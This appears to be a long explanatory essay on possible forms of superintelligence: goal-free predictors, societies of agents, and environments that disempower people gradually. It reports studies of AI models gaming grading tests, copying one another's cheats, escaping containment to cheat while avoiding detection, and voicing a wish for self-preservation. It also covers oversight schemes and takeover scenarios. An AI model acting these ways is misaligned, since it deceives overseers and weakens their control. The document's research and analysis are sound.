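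LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls its result a formal case that rests on assumptions. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that people build around the predictor. The paper sets out what the labelling stage must do but gives no finished method, and it leaves tests of its main assumptions about language to future work. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, which it plans to use to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, initially as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. The Scientist AI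 is a detailed design supported by a mathematical argument, but we don't yet know whether it can match the abilities of current language models.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some predictions change what they predict. Suppose a trusted system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 10%, most customers leave their money where it is, and the bank does have a 10% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, customers rush to withdraw their savings and the chance rises to 99%, so that forecast is accurate too.

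Both forecasts would be accurate if published, but a score for accuracy can still favour one of them. The 99% forecast scores better, with an average loss of about 0.06 compared with about 0.33 for the 10% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If developers trained the system on how its published forecasts turned out, they would be rewarding it for starting bank runs. Training on old records doesn't have this effect, because no forecast can change whether a bank failed in 1931.

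In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about a world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This gives a single answer and removes any reason to steer events, but the answer may be wrong once people read it. In the 2026 design, the system instead predicts what would happen if each candidate forecast were published. Code outside the predictor then chooses among the forecasts that would come true, using rules that people have written down and can inspect. Under a rule to choose the less harmful future, the code would pick 10%. Somebody still has to choose between the two futures for the bank, but that choice is now in the code rather than the predictor.

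Under the rules for training, developers may add the outcomes of past forecasts to the data for a later version, but they may not keep or discard versions according to how well their published forecasts did. Customers normally choose forecasters by their track records. If several companies sold predictors and the ones with the best records survived, the market could favour self-fulfilling forecasts even though no company had trained for them.

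### When the author is an agent

A predictor with no goals may still have to work out what an agent would do. To continue a story about a brilliant fraudster convincingly, it needs to plan a plausible fraud. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined the most worrying version of this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). People will want a superhuman predictor to produce work that no human could, and the predictor may then infer that no human wrote it.

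Suppose a prompt describes a paper from the near future that solves a problem experts have failed to solve for decades. Before accounting for the paper's quality, the predictor assigns a 10% chance that an AI wrote it. If an AI would write something this good half the time and humans only 1% of the time, that chance rises to about 85%. The most likely continuation is then whatever that AI would write. If the predictor also predicts that future AI systems will deceive people, the paper may include a deception. The more ability the prompt calls for, the more likely an AI author becomes. Hubinger and colleagues considered prompts that make a human author more plausible, but such prompts also limit how far the answer can exceed human ability.

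The Scientist AI should avoid the problem because its users ask whether a statement is true rather than how a document would continue. The system would then treat a hidden author's goals as one more thing to explain. But this works only if the system's stated probabilities reflect what it has worked out. Bengio and colleagues require it to reason through statements in ordinary language, but they acknowledge that it could hold information internally that never appears in those statements.

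### Is an oracle just an agent that talks?

An oracle that answers questions affects the world, because people act on its answers and the results shape their next questions. One could describe it as an agent whose actions are pieces of text.

That description fairly describes the oracle's influence, and it shows why restricting a system to text is a weak safeguard. But an agent selects its actions according to their expected effects. A thermometer affects what people wear, but nothing in it selects the reading for that purpose. An oracle becomes an agent when its training, its internal workings or the code around it selects answers for their expected effects.

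It would be easy to write code that uses a predictor to choose actions. The expected-utility rule needs the probability of each outcome given each action, which a good predictor supplies. Given a list of possible actions and a utility function, the code could use these probabilities to score each action and carry out the one with the highest score. The predictor would still have no goals, but the whole system would be an optimising agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't stop people from using the predictor as part of an agent. LawZero is itself researching extensions that act, and hopes to keep the goals in code that people can inspect.

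A minor online proposal tries to remove machine agency completely. It treats intelligence as a static structure, such as the web of connections between words in a language model, which people could explore in something like virtual reality while remaining the only agents. A stored file of numbers is passive, but it doesn't contain finished answers, and somebody has to run a computation to get each one. The proposal doesn't explain who would run these computations, find the useful answers among more possible texts than anyone could read, and act on them. If machines did these jobs, we would again have to ask what kind of systems they were.

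### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning removes the main reason for thinking that a language model has no stake in the world, because the model's score now depends on how a person or program responds to its text. If graders prefer flattery, training favours flattery, even when a plain answer would better predict the truth. Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe this process as rewarding outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them.

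This training may mostly select a character. Alexander suggested in 2023 that if developers punish a model for simulating bad characters, it will simulate good ones, until it plays only the helpful assistant. Alternatively, training may create goals that no character in the original text had and build them into the network itself. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account mainly to models without this training. They thought its effect on the role-play picture was unclear and that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down. They also cited experiments in which some forms of reinforcement learning made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

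Some of the best evidence for the first interpretation comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving dangerous advice. The training didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant wrote insecure code in both cases, but the code suggested a malicious author only in the first. This is what we would expect if training had shifted the model towards a different character. However, the experiment trained the model to imitate examples and didn't use reinforcement learning.

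In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic reported a similar result with reinforcement learning. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the automatic grading. It also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had rewarded it for either. When the researchers told the model during training that such cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

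Character selection explains the first half of that result well, because cheating suggests a dishonest character only when it breaks the rules. But character selection doesn't explain why the model kept cheating. The model cheated because cheating scored well, and giving it permission in the task description didn't remove that incentive. So both interpretations can be partly right about the same model, with a character shaping how it behaves in unfamiliar situations and rewards producing habits that persist when the character changes.

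The incidents of 2026 don't show whether an AI's goals belong to the network itself or to the characters it plays. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* includes examples of agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. They could have been imitating fictional AI villains, or their training could have rewarded finished tasks without catching the cheating. A better test would be to have one trained model play many different characters, including some with no interest in the task, and check which aims persist in every role. If none did, the goals would belong to the characters, but an aim that persisted throughout would look much more like the network's own.

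## Could it be a society of many agents?

One network can write the parts of several characters with opposing goals. If those characters criticise one another's plans, together they may solve problems that none of them could solve alone, and the intelligence would then belong to the group. A superintelligence of this kind would be a collective of many AI systems, or of AI systems and people, that is more capable than any of its members.

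Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed something similar about human minds in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He thought a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to think. When a child stacks blocks, a process called Builder sets off another called Add, which sets off others that find a block, grasp it and put it on top. A rival process, Wrecker, works to knock the tower down. If Builder and Wrecker obstruct each other for long enough, something else, such as hunger, takes over. Most of Minsky's agents don't forecast anything, so they resemble the vacuum cleaner with two instructions more than the one with a map.

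In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply the idea of a society of agents to AI as a whole. They think the usual picture of a single mind improving itself without limit is almost certainly wrong, because earlier jumps in intelligence were social. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let people build on knowledge they hadn't discovered themselves, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy. Evans et al. expect the next jump to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents. These agents could split into copies, share out a task and recombine the results.

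The history is suggestive, but our ancestors couldn't enlarge their brains or copy them, so cooperation was their only quick way to get more done. Engineers can also make a single model bigger.

### An argument inside one model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also have evidence from inside single models. With other researchers, they examined the working that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write out before they answer. They found that it reads like a conversation in which distinct voices propose an approach, question it, check it and settle their differences. By prompting for more of this conversation and amplifying it, the researchers showed that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to talk to themselves like this. The conversational behaviour increases even when developers reward a model only for correct answers.

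This is good evidence that arguing helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that the model contains a society. A student who writes "but what if x is negative?" in the margin is checking her work, and the check helps whether or not we call it a second voice. The voices in a model also share one set of weights and one reward, so they have no separate interests to bargain over. A system could work this way internally and still behave as a single optimising agent.

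### The patchwork hypothesis

A society in the fuller sense has members that different people build, own and instruct. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that such a society could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any single system does, which they call the patchwork hypothesis. AGI is the ability to do any task that humans routinely do.

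Their example is a financial report that no single agent can write. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The coordinator then combines the results.

The economic argument is that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market in specialists develops. Shared technical standards already let agents find tools and pass work to each other. The network gets denser as hiring an agent becomes cheaper and easier. The network might become generally intelligent gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a better coordinator.

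People might not notice such a system, because no company would have built or tested the whole of it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems their members can't, and for clusters of agents that stay connected and interact often. People could belong to the patchwork too. A collective that set its own objectives and hired a chemist to run one experiment would still count, in a weaker sense.

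The hypothesis relied partly on the weaknesses of single agents. In 2025, most models could not manage software tasks that took a person three hours. Models now handle much longer tasks, and one general model could do all four jobs in the financial example, so a patchwork is now less likely to get there first. There are still other reasons to divide the work. For example, a bank won't hand its customer records to another company's agent, however capable it is.

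Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, also expect AGI to arrive through societies of agents that can do more than any one model. They think much of the intelligence lies in the rules and procedures that connect the agents. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, agrees and adds that a named person should be responsible for the whole system, since checking each model separately would miss what the models do together.

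### When is a group one agent?

Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who think some groups are agents in their own right. A company can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of any employee, and can act on them. A financial market also combines what thousands of people know, but it has no plan. A bicycle company that loses a supplier looks for another because it still aims to sell bicycles, whereas when a trader leaves a market, the others carry on trading.

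The predictions about optimising agents apply to a group only if the group's preferences are reasonably consistent. A group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent, as they were on the company board whose majority votes formed a cycle. Votes among AI agents can form a cycle too, and the order of voting then strongly affects the outcome.

Suppose three agents control a battery that supplies a small island. They can use the stored power now, use it this evening, or keep it in reserve. One agent manages ferry charging, which happens in the evening. Another manages electricity costs, and prices are high now and low in the evening. The third prepares for power cuts and would keep the power in reserve for as long as possible.

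| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferries | Evening | Now | Reserve |
| Trading | Now | Reserve | Evening |
| Power cuts | Reserve | Evening | Now |

When the agents vote on two options at a time, the ferry and power-cut agents choose evening over now, the ferry and trading agents choose now over reserve, and the trading and power-cut agents choose reserve over evening. Two votes are enough to win, so the group's preferences form a cycle. No utility function fits that cycle, although one fits each member's preferences.

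If the agents vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides what happens to the battery. The group has no consistent goal, but a member that sets the order could use the group to pursue its own goal.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved what a group's preferences must look like if they *are* consistent. His theorem assumes that every member satisfies the four axioms of expected utility, that the group does too, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. It also assumes that whenever all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

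W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here *x* is an outcome, U₁ to Uₙ are the members' utility functions, w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights, and W is the group's utility. We can also add a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, we can choose non-negative weights.

Suppose the ferry agent gives evening 10 points, now 6 and reserve 0. The trading agent gives now 10, reserve 4 and evening 0, and the power-cut agent gives reserve 10, evening 5 and now 0. With equal weights, the totals are 16 for now, 15 for evening and 14 for reserve, so the group uses the power now. If the power-cut agent's scores count double, the totals are 16, 20 and 24, and the group keeps the power in reserve. Either way the cycle disappears, because the totals reflect how strongly each agent prefers an option, which the votes did not.

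Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group has consistent preferences, so it can't show that a group will have them. It also doesn't supply the weights. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so multiplying all the ferry agent's numbers by ten would describe the same preferences, but it would make evening the winner with equal weights. Somebody has to decide how much one agent's units count against another's, and every member has a reason to fight over that decision.

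Drexler made a related argument in 2019 against assuming that many superintelligent agents would act as one. He pointed out that there is no standard way to add up utilities across agents, and that rational agents can reach an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. A group that does this isn't maximising any positively weighted sum of its members' utilities. Drexler welcomed such disunity because his arrangement of competing designers and critics relies on it.

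Copies of one model may avoid these difficulties. If every member has the same utility function, every vote is unanimous, and any positively weighted sum of their utilities ranks the options as each member does. A million such copies would have the preferences of one agent but could do far more work. Tomašev and colleagues mention that copies may be less misaligned with one another than other agents would be. Genewein and colleagues imagine collectives of nearly identical agents that continuously share what they learn and cooperate extremely closely, though they consider a diverse population organised by competition just as possible.

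Copies of a model share weights, but that doesn't guarantee that they share preferences. The same network can write a woman who defends an oak and an engineer who wants it felled. Even copies with identical instructions can conflict. If two copies serving different users are both instructed to "get my user a table at eight", and only one table is left, they compete for it. Copies form a single agent only if they all have the same goal for the world, regardless of which copy achieves it.

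### How cheating spread between agents

Copies might also behave alike by imitating one another, without sharing a goal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code to get round particular tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could obey and fail a test, or cheat, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly running one OpenAI model, and varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work.

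When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the team's shared record contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents copied, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat with the reviewer's verdict, 59 cheated anyway.

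Some of the cheating didn't depend on other agents. Agents working alone, with nothing to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid removed that sentence, agents in teams with an empty record cheated in only 4 of 68 cases. So the agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission. A teammate's cheat also showed them how to cheat, which may explain why so many agents copied even cheats that had been rejected.

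Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%.

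Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 20% of agents still cheated after a single warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled as accepted in the record.

On the next problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. This counts against the idea that a network in which cheating spreads has become an agent with its own goal of passing the tests. The habit of cheating did persist within a single conversation. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated if the first problem's record had shown an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. So the tendency to cheat depended mainly on what each agent had just read.

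The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A society of copies can therefore be uniformly resistant to cheating or uniformly vulnerable to it. Vaid had planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, so we know more about how cheating spreads than about how often it would start.

### Does adding agents add intelligence?

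Genewein and colleagues list large collectives as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten each year. If that continued for a decade, then for every AI instance running today, we could run more copies than there are people on Earth. Each copy could start with everything the original had learned. Tomašev and colleagues add that one coordinator could deal with every member directly, so the collective would need fewer layers of management than a human organisation.

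In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that large numbers of agents mostly help by getting through many problems faster. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. He also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

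How much it helps to add agents depends partly on how likely each one is to solve the problem. If agents work independently and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 63%, and with a thousand it is almost certain. If each agent's chance is one in ten million, even a million agents have only about a 10% chance. If the agents are all copies that lack the same necessary idea, more copies won't help. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when a computer can check a proof and much harder when the answer is a business strategy.

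The calculation leaves out cooperation, which the case for collectives depends on. Agents that build on one another's partial results might solve a problem that no number of separate attempts would. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is an impressive success, but to tell whether using many agents helped, we would need to know what one agent could have done with the same amount of computation.

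Diminishing returns also affect people. A company that doubles its research staff doesn't double its discoveries. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of human experts, and a swarm could waste most of its effort and still outperform those groups if its members were good enough. Naam's evidence counts strongly against the idea that a billion copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. It is less relevant to a smaller collective of better models, and Smith doubts that the limits of swarms matter much while the underlying models keep improving.

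### A superintelligence that learned alone

A single system could also become superintelligent on its own and then have to operate in a society. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems overbook in response, and pricing systems react to the apparent demand. Although every system has done its job, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

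Trivedi and colleagues describe a way of developing AI as "solipsistic", after the philosophical view that only one's own mind is sure to exist. Developers train models on fixed text, adjust them against a fixed scoring system and test them on fixed benchmarks, none of which reacts to the model. In the usual mathematics, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation s′, doesn't depend on the system's policy. Once people use the system, others watch what it does and adapt, so a change of policy changes those chances. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour.

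Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society settles on one stable arrangement instead of another, so they deny that it is a task a system can master alone. They also point to pricing algorithms that have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Making each system follow its instructions, or even giving it good values, wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of failure.

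Genewein and colleagues reply that the Legg–Hutter score covers all computable tasks, including cooperative tasks and tasks in changing environments, so a system that maximises the score wouldn't, in principle, be solipsistic. They concede that avoiding a solipsistic superintelligence in practice is an important problem that goes beyond scoring models on mostly static tasks.

Their reply shows that a high scorer would be good at predicting others and adapting to them, but not that a society of high scorers would settle on a good arrangement. Suppose two reservation systems each choose between honest and phantom bookings. If both are honest, each gets 4. If both make phantom bookings, each gets 2. If only one does, it gets 3 and the honest one gets 0. A system therefore does best by being honest if its rival is honest (4 rather than 3) and by making phantom bookings if its rival does (2 rather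 than 0). Mutual honesty and mutual phantom booking are both stable, and two perfect optimisers that start in the worse arrangement will stay there, because neither gains by changing alone.

They could escape by agreeing to change together, and greater intelligence should make it easier to see the benefit of a deal. But each would need some assurance that the other would keep to it. The original theory behind the score can't be used to predict how two of the highest-scoring agents would interact, because it covers only computable worlds, and a world that contains a second AIXI isn't computable.

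### Rules for a society of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want to provide that assurance through the rules of the economy in which agents deal with each other. They propose four layers of safeguards, and assume that each layer will sometimes fail but that different layers will mostly fail for different reasons.

The design of the market comes first. Agents would trade inside a "sandbox", a controlled economy whose connections to the outside world are limited and monitored. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), classifies such economies by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how easily things pass in and out. Within the sandbox, the rules would include these:

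- Every agent has an identity that nobody can forge, linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log records what it does.
- Before taking on risky work, an agent deposits a bond. It loses the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
- Agents pay for the trouble they cause. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant pays a high fee, because it makes searching slower and less accurate for everybody else.
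- An agent's registered role limits which data and tools it can use. Barriers between parts of the market stop, say, a code-running agent from directly calling one that holds private data.
- "Circuit breakers" slow or halt activity if transactions surge or one group starts to monopolise resources.

The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to malicious instructions and a reliable way to stop it. A society of agents is harder to stop than a single system. If the company in the cancer example ordered a halt, the order would also have to reach every agent that another agent had hired. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a record of all delegated work.

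In the third layer, people and monitoring software would look for sudden jumps in what a group of agents can do, and after an accident, investigators would reconstruct what went wrong. Some of the thresholds for intervention would be secret, because agents would learn to stay just below any they knew about.

The last layer is law. Courts could hold a collective liable as they do a company, insurers could charge more for riskier agents, and regulators could stop any collective from gathering too much computing power. International agreements would keep badly behaved agents from moving to a country with weaker rules.

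The scheme's central conflict, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, is that a sandboxed economy is useful only if it affects the outside world, but every channel through which it does so is also a possible way out. Human approval of important actions may fail if there are too many to check. Safety checks cost money, so safer agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay more for a certificate. The central registry and monitors would also be a target for anyone who wanted to control the market, including a powerful collective of agents. Many of the safeguards don't yet exist in finished form.

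Vaid's experiments suggest changes to the details. A shared record makes agents accountable, but the cheating also spread through it. Vaid recommends calling work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. It may also help to keep some records where overseers can read them and other agents can't. If the workers, judges and monitors are all copies of one model, they may well all fail for the same reason.

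Evans and colleagues take a similar approach, which they call institutional alignment. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. The researchers want comparable roles for AI. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while other systems check the government's own AI.

Despite his doubts about swarms, Naam prefers a world of many AIs to a world with one. His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026) argues that plural societies have proved more resilient and done more for people's freedom, so anyone who thinks AI is an exception needs very strong evidence. But those societies were made up of people who wanted different things. If most AIs were copies with the same preferences about the world, they could act as a unit as easily as the single AI he wants to avoid.

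## Could it be an environment rather than an actor?

A superintelligence might be an environment that shapes what people and machines can do, as a city does. Streets, rents and bus routes strongly affect where people live and work, although the city has no aims and nobody planned the whole of it. We can ask what each member of a society of agents is trying to do, but asking this about a city's residents explains only part of how the city works.

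### Superintelligence without a machine

The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence of this kind is thousands of years old. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in November 2025 in which he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligent, because they can do things no person can do alone. One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories introduced after the Second World War. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers shared only the most relevant facts about the wider process, which let workers improve their own steps.

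Weyl's claim is about the past and present, and whether it is true depends on how superintelligence is defined. Ordinary companies don't meet Bostrom's definition or the stricter one from Genewein and colleagues. Weyl's standard is lower, since a group qualifies if it can do more than its members. His examples still show that people can live within systems far more capable than themselves, and that such a system doesn't need a single mind. But all of these systems were made of people, who could refuse to take part.

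Weyl also recommends that engineers not build AI as something separate from people. He thinks doing so makes it dangerous, because it lacks the feedback that keeps it stable, and less useful, because it has no place in how people work.

### A summary of what people have written

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare today's AI models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that other people have gathered.

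A market price compresses a great deal of information into one number. If frost destroys a coffee harvest, the price of beans rises, and a café owner on another continent buys fewer without needing to hear about the frost. A large model does something similar with text. According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

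Every such summary leaves things out. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building. Large models are least accurate about situations that are rare in their training data, so they could make a culture more uniform without anyone wanting that.

Farrell and colleagues accept that future AI systems may be more like agents, but deny that making large models bigger will turn them into agents. Farrell and Shalizi repeat this in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and point out that people have long talked about nations, bureaucracies and even markets as if they were persons with intentions.

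The 2025 article's grouping of language models with library catalogues no longer describes well what the models can do. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that have since done things no catalogue can, such as constructing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and finding, confirming and drafting repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The comparison better describes how models affect people, because a very large number of readers now get what other people have written through a few models.

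### A world inside a computer

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a literal environment, a simulated world a little like the online game Second Life, where a future society lives. Its inhabitants are uploaded human minds or artificial ones, and he asks what they and the people outside would notice as their computers improved.

Suppose new computers run the whole simulation a thousand times faster. Its inhabitants' thoughts and surroundings speed up together, so the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. For people outside, a simulated year now takes about nine hours. They could record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further behind. Eventually the simulation might look like random noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise.

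If the extra computing power goes into adding inhabitants instead, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone inside or outside the simulation observing it. People outside would still be affected if the simulation needed ever more matter for its computers, because they would be competing with it for resources and would probably lose.

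Hutter fills his world with agents, so it doesn't replace the agent model. He expects competition to favour inhabitants that want more computing power. They will tend to get it and spread, so before long most of the population will want it. On his account, then, an environment with no goal of its own would fill up with optimising agents. He mentions an alternative, a society so tightly regulated that it might be called a single organism, but leaves it aside.

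### Outcomes that nobody chose

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and she catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away might find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

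Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, explains that roles and market structure account for these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do. The presence of monopolies, regulators or unions matters more than who runs which company.

Suppose three firms in a small country prepare tax returns. Each charges $100 per return and spends $70 of that on wages. An AI system then becomes available that does the same work for $20.

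The first owner is fond of her staff and keeps them. The second replaces his staff and cuts the price to $80. He now makes $40 on each return, while a rival that matched his price and kept its staff would lose $10. The first owner must therefore automate or lose her customers. Once all three firms have automated, they undercut one another until the price reaches $45.

| Per return | With staff | With AI |
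|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $45 |
| Wages | $70 | $0 |
| Payment to the AI supplier | $0 | $20 |
| Other costs | $20 | $20 |
| Profit | $10 | $5 |

Customers save $55 on each return, but the staff lose $70. If the customers and the staff are broadly the same people, they lose $15 per return overall. Even the owners now earn less per return. None of the owners wanted this, and all the AI system did was fill in tax forms correctly. If the first two owners had swapped personalities, the only difference would have been who automated first.

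In earlier waves of automation, many staff would have moved to other work, and if that work paid them more than $15 for each return they used to prepare, people would have gained overall. The example ends badly only if AI can also do the new work more cheaply.

Critch tells a longer story about a "production web" of automated companies. In one version, AI replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, the banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict regulations relax them or fall behind. In every version, the companies end up trading with each other faster than people can follow. For years people receive cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. In the end the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

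Competition alone wouldn't produce that ending. Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost very little in such a productive economy, so a company whose owners cared about people could compete just as hard and give its profits to them. For disaster to follow, the owners must also lose control of what their companies pursue, or fail to agree on limits while they still can. Critch's story includes both failures. The companies' real objectives are encoded in trained networks that nobody understands, and governments eventually find that they can't close the companies without a civil war. The story therefore depends partly on the familiar problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its owner intended.

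### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general reason why people might lose control. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they couldn't function without people. Voting and boycotts give people some deliberate influence, but this dependence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

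"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the economy. US workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Because people spend their wages on what they want, companies have a reason to produce it. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and so does people's influence over what companies produce. Companies that insist on close human oversight become slower than their rivals. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take them over.

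People could remain rich and still lose influence if they lived on investments or state payments while AI systems made a growing share of the decisions about what to build. In a worse case, automated companies would outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities would become unaffordable. Owning shares might not be enough protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

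In culture, the corresponding safeguard is that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. A creed that ruined every community that adopted it tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could survive with hardly any human believers.

A small example is "Sydney", the volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Sydney did little damage. It spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

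States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and often listen to them less. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would no longer face that risk. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the ministers who passed them and ran the offices that applied them.

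Oil revenue doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a strong democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a while.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct the economy would only move the problem from the economy to the state. The government in the tax example could tax the AI supplier and pay the former staff a pension, but the staff would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They would have less leverage if it later cut the pension. Companies could also use their wealth to influence public opinion and the law, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

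*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is questionable as long as chip factories and power grids need skilled workers, customers and stable governments. A society in serious trouble might stop improving its AI well before people had lost control of it. The assumption becomes more plausible as machines take over more of the work.

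### No date for the takeover

If a superintelligence is a single optimising agent, we should expect open conflict once it is strong enough. If it is more like an environment, people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operator asked and switched off when told.

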